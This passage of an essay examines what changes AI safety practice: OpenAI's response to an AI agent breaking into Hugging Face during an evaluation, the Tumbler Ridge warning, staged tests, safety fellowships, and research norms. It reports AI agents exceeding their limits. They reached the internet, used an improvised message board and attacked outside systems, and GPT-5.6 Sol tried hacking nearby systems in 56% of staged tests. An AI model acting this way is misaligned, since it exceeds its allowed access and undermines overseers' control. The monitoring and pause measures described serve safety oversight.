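The company described its response in the incident report and in two other posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was a stronger model that OpenAI was preparing for release, and it was not involved in the break-in. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the timeline, is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

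| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one before restarting |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Judged that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and extended monitoring to every use of it with tools |
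| 18 August | Announced stronger isolation for risky research, and compulsory monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better train or take tests with tools |
| 26 August | Published its technical report and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had held back for longer |
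| 1 September | Announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release |

If staff receive one of the most serious alerts from the new monitoring and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI gave up computing power and accepted research delays to make these changes, which makes them better evidence than a promise. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Still, nearly everything in the timeline is OpenAI's description of its own conduct. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published an independent investigation of how the models had behaved, but findings about the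 models don't show whether staff now follow the 30-minute rule.

It is also hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its safety framework already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level for hacking, and Astra seemed to have reached it. A week later, in its incident report, OpenAI attributed the stronger safeguards to both the break-in and Astra's apparent hacking ability.

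The dates help show what caused some of the changes. OpenAI halted the code-running research immediately after the break-in and says the break-in was the reason. On 7 August, it decided to monitor all of Astra's work with tools because of the finding about Astra. Either the break-in or the finding could have caused most of the other changes. Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably still have tightened its controls for Astra, perhaps later and less thoroughly.

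An earlier, smaller warning had changed much less. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who responded to a related system failure on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. Security staff closed the gaps they had found and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents were online again and had a new message board.

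The May evidence was real and came from OpenAI's own machines, but it involved no outside victim or public audience, and it hadn't reached anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. The view that events change minds needs to account at least for whom an event harms and who learns of it.

### Changes elsewhere

The break-in affected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 28 July he told a podcast that the industry might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt. This was a notable shift for a leading advocate of faster progress, and he was in a position to act on it. But his statement was conditional and concerned the whole industry, so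 it commits OpenAI to very little.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) mentions that Anthropic and Meta also recently disclosed incidents. Meta's model had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up its test incorrectly. OpenAI's earlier disclosure may have made the two companies more willing to disclose their own incidents, but the timing alone can't establish that.

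Anthropic drew a different practical conclusion from the summer's events. In June it had called for a mechanism that would let the world's developers pause together. In mid-August it said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a company can want a way for developers to pause together and still think its own precautions are enough for now. But within a month it was clear that the events had not pushed every developer towards the same practice.

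### The warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Hugging Face break-in harmed computer systems. OpenAI had faced a much graver event five months earlier, and some of its staff had wanted to act before it happened.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The Next Web (2026), following a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody. The user opened another, which the company failed to notice. The authorities say that in February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

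Accounts differ on why the staff did not prevail. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 complaints filed that September by people who were at the school. They allege that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the safety staff. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part. Either way, the employees who recommended calling the police were already convinced of the danger but lacked the power to decide.

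On 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers had questioned the company in Ottawa, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for artificial intelligence. The letter said that under its current criteria OpenAI would report the account it had closed in June 2025. It also promised to:

- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts;
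- review periodically the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violations;
- direct users in distress to help in their own area.

Less than a month after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria for calling the police. At least some of the work on the looser criteria therefore came before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not say. The promises of direct police contacts and further reviews are more clearly linked to the shooting, but they also followed a meeting at which ministers had demanded action. Politicians, lawyers and reporters respond to an event of this kind, and their influence is difficult to separate from that of the event itself.

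There is little evidence of how OpenAI acted afterward. The minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would review previously flagged accounts and report any that met the new standard. The company did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI. The suit alleges that promised reforms never arrived, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), but this is only the province's side of the case.

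The nearest thing to a measurement is OpenAI's statement in the autumn that it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. A rise from 20 referrals in the same months of 2025 would mean that OpenAI had transformed its practice, but growth in ChatGPT's use could explain a rise from 180. Regular figures may settle this, since OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

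### Staged demonstrations

Developers can put a model in a situation where misbehaving would benefit it and record what it does, without waiting for an accident. OpenAI built such a test after July. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and left nearby systems they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

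OpenAI published that result as part of its case that Astra was ready for release. The same test that gives a reason for delay when a model misbehaves becomes an argument for release once a newer model passes it. The pass is reassuring only to the extent that good behavior in a mock-up predicts good behavior in the real situation.

Tests of both ability and behaviour have changed what OpenAI does. In one assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI responded to its findings about Astra's hacking abilities by monitoring more closely, pausing work and restricting access to the most advanced of those abilities. In September, it decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed misbehaviour.

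In both cases, the people running the tests worked for the company that had to decide, and the decision was already scheduled. For Astra, the company also had a written rule about what a bad result would require, so a manager who thought the danger was exaggerated would still have had to explain why the company was ignoring its own policy. Less persuasion is needed when people have agreed in advance what a result will mean. In the usual idea of a demonstration, by contrast, researchers publish a striking example and hope that developers elsewhere take notice.

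Demonstrations can also have their largest effect on people who don't build AI. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

### One event, several lessons

People can agree on the facts of an event and disagree about what to do in response. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes widely about language models, called the Hugging Face story "wild" and argued in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that unequal access to the strongest models makes software harder to secure. That would be a reason to give more defenders access to powerful models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, described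 closely watching agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring", which makes the failure sound like a lapse in ordinary good practice. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking governments to make a slowdown possible.

OpenAI's own description of the breach changed too. In *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), Malwarebytes interpreted the company's 28 July update as presenting an isolated event. By 26 August, OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The longer investigation is a good reason for the change, but engineers who read only the first version could reasonably have concluded that they didn't need to act.

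An impressive demonstration can also make companies hurry. The release of ChatGPT helped persuade Hinton and Bengio that AI was becoming dangerous. Google's managers reacted to the same release by declaring a "code red", and the company announced a rival chatbot within about ten weeks. Both groups took ChatGPT as evidence that AI had advanced further than people thought, but that evidence did not determine what they should do about it.

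Researchers also lack a good way to measure how much an event changes practice. A training course can assign places by lottery to create a comparison group, but news of a break-in reaches every developer at once. Anthropic is a poor comparison group for OpenAI because Anthropic's staff read the same reports and the company had security incidents of its own. Comparing a company's practices before and after an event is little better when a new model arrives in the same few weeks, as with Astra.

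The events available for study are also a skewed sample. Reporters and researchers look closely at accidents that forced a company to respond, while a warning that staff notice and then forget leaves little trace. The sighting in late May became public only because a far worse incident followed in July and OpenAI went back through its records. Other companies may have had similar warnings with no serious incident afterward. Nobody outside those companies would know that the warnings had changed nothing.

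## The view that fellowships matter because they bring in new people

Supporters of fellowships would rather start with people who are still choosing a career or want to change one than rely on arguments or alarming events to persuade people who already have jobs, research agendas and opinions. Fellowships look for applicants who already lean towards AI safety, train them for a few weeks or months, and introduce them to employers. If this works, it changes who builds and tests AI systems without having to change established researchers' minds.

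A large part of the case for this view is that persuasion is slow. Few of the mid-career professionals Arkose emailed replied. Younger researchers seem easier to interest. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* re-examined AI Impacts' 2022 survey and found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research than those with more experience.

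*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, makes the fullest argument for this view. It argues that a researcher can contribute more by using her time to bring an equally talented friend into the field for good than by spending it on safety research, because the field gains the friend's whole career. The funder's evidence that such efforts succeed is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on major global risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey in arguing that the field would have grown much less without organised recruitment.

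The survey supports this view less strongly than it appears to. The funder ran it and found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about. The survey also mostly reached people who had stayed in the field, so it could not count those who took a course and went back to their old jobs. Fellowships were also a minor influence at the time. University groups got 82 mentions, while MATS, now the best-known fellowship, got six, although it had only started in the winter of 2021–22.

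### From application to job

MATS stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and it has since begun running three cohorts a year. MATS describes the process for the cohort that starts in January 2027:

1. Applicants describe their background, answer some questions, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test.
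2. Those who pass and want to do experimental research take one or two further tests of their coding and research judgement.
3. Applicants rank the research groups they would like to join. The mentors who lead the groups, some of them employees of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, often interview applicants or set them work tests, and then rank them too.
4. MATS matches the two sets of rankings and makes offers.
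5. Fellows spend about 12 weeks on a research project with their mentor. MATS currently gives each of them $19,200 to live on, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food.

A research manager meets fellows regularly and helps with stalled projects. Fellows present posters at a symposium at the end of the programme, and some then get an extension of six months or more. Fellows who later look for work have a project to show employers and often a reference from a well-known researcher.

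MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.5%, according to its own analysis of how it selects fellows (MATS, 2026). Applicants don't always need a background in the field. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how someone with no machine learning experience on their résumé applied and joined a group run by OpenAI's safety team.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

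MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In its announcement for summer 2026, it had reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025, and said that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. The drop may be because the newer figure includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job.

MATS published more detail about an earlier survey. Richards reports that 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46%, answered it in 2024. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment work and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or about 56 people. The share of all alumni from those programmes doing either could be from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the other 85 or so were.

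Among MATS alumni who had published, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without the programme, a category that combines weak and strong beliefs. MATS found that 10% thought the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have found another way into the field.

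In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni what they had gained. It counted 32 mentions of greater technical skill, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections and 21 of a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, but the three answers about getting noticed and hired total 75 mentions. MATS warns that the survey mostly attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The survey doesn't reliably show where alumni work, because MATS's table and commentary give different figures. The table puts the share at AI safety organisations between 83% and 100% in every cohort, while the commentary puts it at 50% to 80% or more.

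### How much of the 80% a programme can claim

Suppose a programme admits 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 50 later work in AI safety. The programme can advertise that 80% of its alumni are in the field, but its effect on entry is that 80% minus the share of the 50 who would have entered without it. The table shows how quickly the effect shrinks as that share rises, and what each additional entrant costs if the programme spends $50,000 per fellow. All the figures are invented.

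| Fellows who would have entered anyway | Fellows who entered because of the programme | Effect in percentage points | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 40 | 80 | $62,500 |
| 10 (20%) | 30 | 60 | $83,000 |
| 20 (40%) | 20 | 40 | $125,000 |
| 30 (60%) | 10 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 35 (70%) | 5 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 40 (80%) | 0 | 0 | No additional people |

A funder who doesn't know whether the share is 60% or 70% can't tell whether an additional safety worker costs $250,000 or $500,000.

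Careful selection raises the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants would enter without any help. If the selectors are good at recognising determined people, 30 of those 100 may be among the 50 they admit. If 40 of the 50 fellows then enter the field, the programme's true effect is 20 percentage points. An evaluator who compares the fellows with all 950 rejected applicants, 70 of whom enter, will estimate the effect at 73 points. If she uses only the 50 rejected applicants who came closest to a place, and 25 of them enter, her estimate falls to 30 points, which is still too high but much closer.

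The calculation leaves out speed. If the 30 determined fellows each start a year sooner, the programme has added 30 years of work as well as ten people. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, says the point of the programme is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some would have found the same jobs without it. The argument appeals most to people who expect AI to overtake human researchers within a few years, because on that timeline a year's delay could remove much of a career's value.

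It also leaves out the other applicants. A fellow hired by a safety organisation adds little if the runner-up was just as good. In late 2025, MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described extremely selective hiring that shuts out promising candidates. If employers have more good applicants than posts, fellowships partly decide who gets hired. But a well-trained fellow may do work that nobody else would have done if employers would rather leave a post empty than lower their standards.

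### ARENA and BlueDot Impact

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires. For January 2026 it received about 370 applications for 30 places. One of its two main selection criteria was how likely an applicant was to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, so it favoured people already likely to reach the outcome that other programmes count as a success.

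Participants seem to have decided on AI safety before the course began. ARENA found that their average confidence that it was the right field for them rose only from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Their ratings of their own skills rose much more, from 3.7 to 7.0 in analysing the inner workings of models and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluating language models. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.4 weeks on average. Nobody tested their skills at the end, and people can misjudge their own progress, but five weeks of teaching more plausibly improved their engineering than changed what they wanted to do.

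BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 alumni. It offers free online courses of 25 to 40 hours and grants for people leaving their jobs to enter the field. It advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or explain how it calculated the figure.

The results of a 2022 alignment course are more informative. The organisers, who went on to run courses at BlueDot, admitted 342 of 450 applicants and later looked them all up online rather than relying only on survey responses. At the start, 18 were working on AI safety, and by early 2024, 123 were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned something else or nothing in particular, and the organisers believe most of them would not be in the field without the course.

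Only about six percentage points of the 31-point increase therefore come from people whose direction changed. The course may not have caused all six, since ChatGPT appeared in the same year and drew many people to the subject. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have given up without the course's help. BlueDot claims that the 85 found useful roles sooner.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

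None of the three programmes has published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected, and neither have 14 similar AI safety programmes, including fellowships at Anthropic and Cambridge. Most reject far more applicants than they accept, and they already have the scores and contact details needed for a comparison. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, has said it will try to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail, according to Kidd, but has not released the evaluations.

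Kidd objects to assigning places by lottery because mentors are volunteers who expect to choose their fellows, and a poor match would waste the time of people he thinks the field can't spare. Results would also take six to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do. MATS had a waiting list of about 63 people in summer 2026, and researchers' jobs and papers are mostly public.

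The waiting list would make a reasonable comparison group because selection among strong applicants involves a good deal of luck. MATS found that, in three cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. Only successful applicants received ratings, so the analysis can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

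Some rejected applicants also apply again. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or about 26%, had applied before. Some people in any comparison group of rejected applicants would later get into MATS or join another fellowship, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

Future Academy, a six-month course in 2022–23 for students and young professionals, covered AI along with other global problems. Its organisers also surveyed the top 30 rejected applicants who were not already heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and 14 replied. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows and 71% of the rejected applicants who replied said they had changed their careers in ways that would do more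 good.

Without comparing fellows to the people who didn't get in, Future Academy could have claimed the full 92%. The comparison reduces the apparent effect to 21 percentage points, and groups this small could differ by that much through chance. The difference could also reflect selection, because the organisers chose the fellows they thought were more promising. The study is too weak to settle how well fellowships work, but it shows that a comparison group can greatly reduce the apparent effect.

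Even a good study of near misses would provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection and may account for much of a programme's value. Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote about his conversations with academics, is one example. He received a book on the dangers of superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and had a grant for that work before he joined MATS in early 2023, so MATS could not count him as a career change. But he used the fellowship to settle on a research agenda and find colleagues, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," he told the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who acknowledges cherry-picking such testimonials to some extent.

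### Objections to the pipeline

People in the field have long worried that programmes meant to reduce danger may train people who increase it. The skills ARENA teaches are also useful for making models more capable, and frontier developers pay very well. So far, few alumni seem to have gone into that work. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. A quick count that relied partly on guesswork found that roughly 4.5% of the more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. People who left safety may be less inclined to answer their old programme's survey, so the MATS figure could be too low.

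MATS replies that safety has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so each addition matters more. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sends 100 people to each side enlarges capabilities work by 1% and safety work by 10%. This argument is persuasive if safety research needs to keep pace with capabilities. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the main danger is how soon very powerful systems arrive, because 100 extra capabilities researchers bring that date closer whatever the ratio. People in safety jobs can also end up advancing capabilities. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it made chatbots much easier to sell.

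Critics also point out that new recruits have no say over releases. When OpenAI's staff flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, the company's leaders decided what to do, and a researcher three months out of a fellowship has even less influence than those staff did. The programmes can answer that some alumni rise quickly or create their own positions. Kidd took part in MATS's pilot and was helping to run the programme by late 2022, and about one in ten alumni has co-founded a start-up. Founders outside the AI companies can test models and publish their findings, although they have no vote on releases.

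A third complaint is that selection may narrow the range of opinion. In summer 2026 MATS gave applicants a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the aim was to learn whether people were working on safety "for the right reasons". A later MATS analysis called the score an effective, low-effort screen. It saves mentors from reading applications by people with no real interest in the subject, but it could also deter or exclude people who know the subject well and disagree with the reference ranking. A researcher who worries more about misuse than about misaligned AI, as some of Gates's interviewees did, might lose marks for an informed opinion.

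ARENA deliberately advertises through a few channels whose readers already know about AI safety. This fills its 30 places efficiently but does nothing to reduce the insularity that academics like Naomi Saphra complain about. The programmes do have some variety. MATS has seven tracks, including policy, computer security and biosecurity, and says it picks some mentors specifically to add variety. ARENA's 2026 cohort included mid-career software engineers and people from Argentina, Turkey, Canada, Europe and the US. Future Academy recruited mostly people with little previous involvement in effective altruism, and three of its fellows said an organiser had pushed the movement's ideas so hard that they felt less like engaging with it.

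### Whether alumni change the teams they join

The programmes' best-documented results are in research. MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. Those citations are better evidence than a satisfaction score because they show that other researchers use the work, but they don't show that developers have changed their safety practices. A developer can cite a method for detecting deception without running it before a release.

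No published evidence from MATS, ARENA or BlueDot shows that a team tested more, reported more incidents or delayed a release because an alumnus joined it. The programmes track alumni only as far as their job titles. To measure an alumnus's effect on a team, an evaluator would need the team's testing records from before and after the alumnus arrived, and those of a similar team that hired somebody else. Companies rarely let outsiders see these records.

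The effect may also be hard to find because alumni tend to join safety teams and research organisations, where colleagues already agree that testing matters. A new hire there adds to the safety work without having to persuade anyone. The engineers who build the products and the managers who schedule the releases work elsewhere in the company, and most have never applied for a fellowship.

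## The view that professional norms change practice

People who put their hopes in professional norms want safety practices to spread through engineers copying their colleagues. A new hire who sees her colleagues add tests to every code change will probably start doing the same within weeks, even if no one explains why. Norms can also reach engineers who would never apply for a fellowship, because they still notice what other engineers do.

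This view is appealing because norms can change what people do without changing their minds. Months of debate hardly changed the forecasters' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, but a norm can get someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated to run a safety test, as long as she doesn't want to be the only person on her team who skips it. The norm also continues to influence newcomers after the people who started it have left.

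### What people expect of one another

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes two beliefs that sustain a norm. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, such as "most authors in my field release their code". A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one should do, such as "reviewers think I ought to release mine". On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule provided they hold both beliefs. An engineer who would test her model even if nobody else did is acting on her own convictions. If her colleagues all praise testing but never do any, she has reason to think they don't mean it.

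People can also be wrong about what their peers think. Suppose 14 of the 20 researchers in a laboratory would like to spend a week checking each new model for misuse before publishing it. None of them says so, and each assumes the others would find the check fussy, so the laboratory publishes without it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An anonymous poll could correct the mistake in an afternoon without changing anyone's opinion of the check itself.

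AI research may have a similar problem. Large majorities in the surveys by Field and AI Impacts took safety seriously, but the results don't show whether researchers know how many of their colleagues agree with them.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS tried to make thinking about harm a normal part of publishing. They told everyone who submitted a paper to add a section on its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the section did not apply, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

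Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 accepted papers and found that only 10% had opted out of including an ethics statement. Even among theory papers, 75% included some attempt at one. The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and similar questions.

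The content was much more uneven. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", although counting synonyms is a crude measure. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample closely and found that some researchers recommended ways to reduce the harms they described. Others mentioned no harms, or discussed only the effects on their own technical field.

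In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked 50 researchers about the requirement. About three-quarters of them had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some supporters of the requirement said the thinking involved had been the most valuable part. The sample of 50 volunteers is small for a conference with more than 9,000 submissions, but their answers are consistent with the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found.

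In Bicchieri's terms, authors could expect everyone else to write something, but they had little reason to think that anyone cared whether it was good. The requirement also came late, after authors had already chosen the problem, collected the data and run the experiments. None of these studies identifies a project that somebody dropped or redesigned because of the statement, though none was designed to look for one.

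In 2021, the organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist that included a question about negative impacts. They said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS now rejects papers without the checklist before review, according to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), and authors justify each answer in one or two sentences. Under the guidelines reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, such as better image generators making better deepfakes. Authors who don't discuss social impact should explain why.

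Two papers from 2026 show how differently authors can complete the same form. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* answers yes, noting that its own impact is negligible but that the wider field could do harm, which the appendices discuss. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, a statistics paper, answers no. It points to one benefit and adds, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." That is honest, but it doesn't explain why the paper left the harms out.

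### Sharing code

NeurIPS had made a narrower request a year earlier. Under its 2019 policy, the organisers expected, but did not require, researchers to release their code if their accepted paper presented a new algorithm. The aim was reproducibility, meaning that other researchers can get the same results from the same data and code. Authors also had to complete a checklist about their experimental methods, and the organisers invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers.

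Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. Researchers had objected that some data were confidential, companies had trade secrets to protect, and some experiments were too expensive for anyone to repeat. Many company authors supplied code anyway, often after their paper had been accepted. In 3,881 reviews of papers without code, the reviewer wished it had been available. Authors form normative expectations from this kind of evidence.

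The policy seems less decisive given the longer trend. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with a link to open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. At NeurIPS, the share rose by about 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and about 4.9 points a year afterwards.

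Coakley and colleagues compared adoption trends before and after conference organisers introduced a checklist or similar guidance, for seven documentation practices at each of the five conferences. The trend was steeper afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, no better than chance. The organisers apparently wrote down a norm that was already spreading among researchers. The guidance may still have helped, since adoption tends to slow once the most willing authors have joined in, and nobody knows how much it would have slowed without the guidance.

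Descriptions of computer hardware were the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that included one rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 a year after it. Authors already knew this detail and could add it in a sentence, but many had never thought to include it.

Coakley and colleagues counted links without testing them. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) tried to download the code from papers at five conferences, including two on computer vision (CVPR and ICCV). The table shows the share of accepted papers for which they found usable training or testing code, calculated from their counts.

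| Conference | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| ICML | 31% | 42% | 44% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | 41% |

In 2025, the rates are better described as levelling off at around half than as the "marked decline" that Hicsonmez and colleagues report at all five conferences. Their counts show a clear fall only at ICCV. NeurIPS slipped from 51% in 2024 to 49%, and ICML rose slightly.

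Some of the missing code was behind dead links. Other authors had set up a page containing only a short description, or had promised "code coming soon" more than a year earlier. Even when code is released, it can lack things the organisers asked for. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) compares code released with papers at three conferences in 2024. NeurIPS guidelines ask for a licence file, which tells other people whether they may reuse the code, but NeurIPS had the smallest share of releases with one.

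Releasing code changes the work because other people can run it and find mistakes. It is less certain whether research became more reliable. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the 2019 programme improved the quality of papers. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the decade, but they inferred this from an earlier study in which researchers tried to reproduce only 22 papers of the relevant kinds.

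### Why code spread more easily than reflection

A reader can find out in a few seconds whether a paper links to code, and in a few minutes whether the link works. Authors therefore learn quickly whether their peers share code, and reviewers can complain when it is missing. But nobody can tell from a 169-word statement whether its author thought about harm for two weeks or ten minutes, so authors can't see how carefully their peers reflect, and reviewers can't catch those who don't.

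The tasks also differ in difficulty. An author who has run an experiment already has the code, and tidying it up is tedious but finite. It is harder to know when to stop thinking about the consequences of a general-purpose method, and some of the researchers Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed felt unqualified to assess them. When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples.

Self-interest also encourages researchers to share code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code received, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Better papers may be more likely to come with code, but researchers who believe that sharing brings citations still have a reason to share. They gain little by describing a serious danger in their own work, and doing so may give a reviewer a reason to object.

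Requests spread more easily when they take little effort to meet, but that also limits what they can achieve. An author can upload her code without reconsidering any decision about the research. To change which projects go ahead, somebody has to ask about harm before the work starts. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University have tried this by making ethical reflection a condition of research funding.

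Conference organisers could also ask for something easier to check, such as whether the authors tested a new model for a particular misuse and where the results are. Authors would find this harder to answer with a vague paragraph, but they might run only that test and ignore other dangers.

### Model cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes how its developers trained and tested it, what it is for, and where it is likely to fail. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019, and Hugging Face encourages developers to write one for each model they upload.

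*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 43% (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers of popular models had largely accepted that they should write model cards.

The content of the model cards followed the same pattern as code and impact statements. Training sections, which a developer can copy from her own settings, appeared in 74% of the cards, while only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models did better, with 39% describing limitations. Just 2% of all cards covered environmental impact, and software had written about 85% of those sections. Automation can make a norm take almost no effort to follow, but the developer may never read the result.

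The gap remained three years later. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's design, its computing needs and how its developers measured performance. Only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings.

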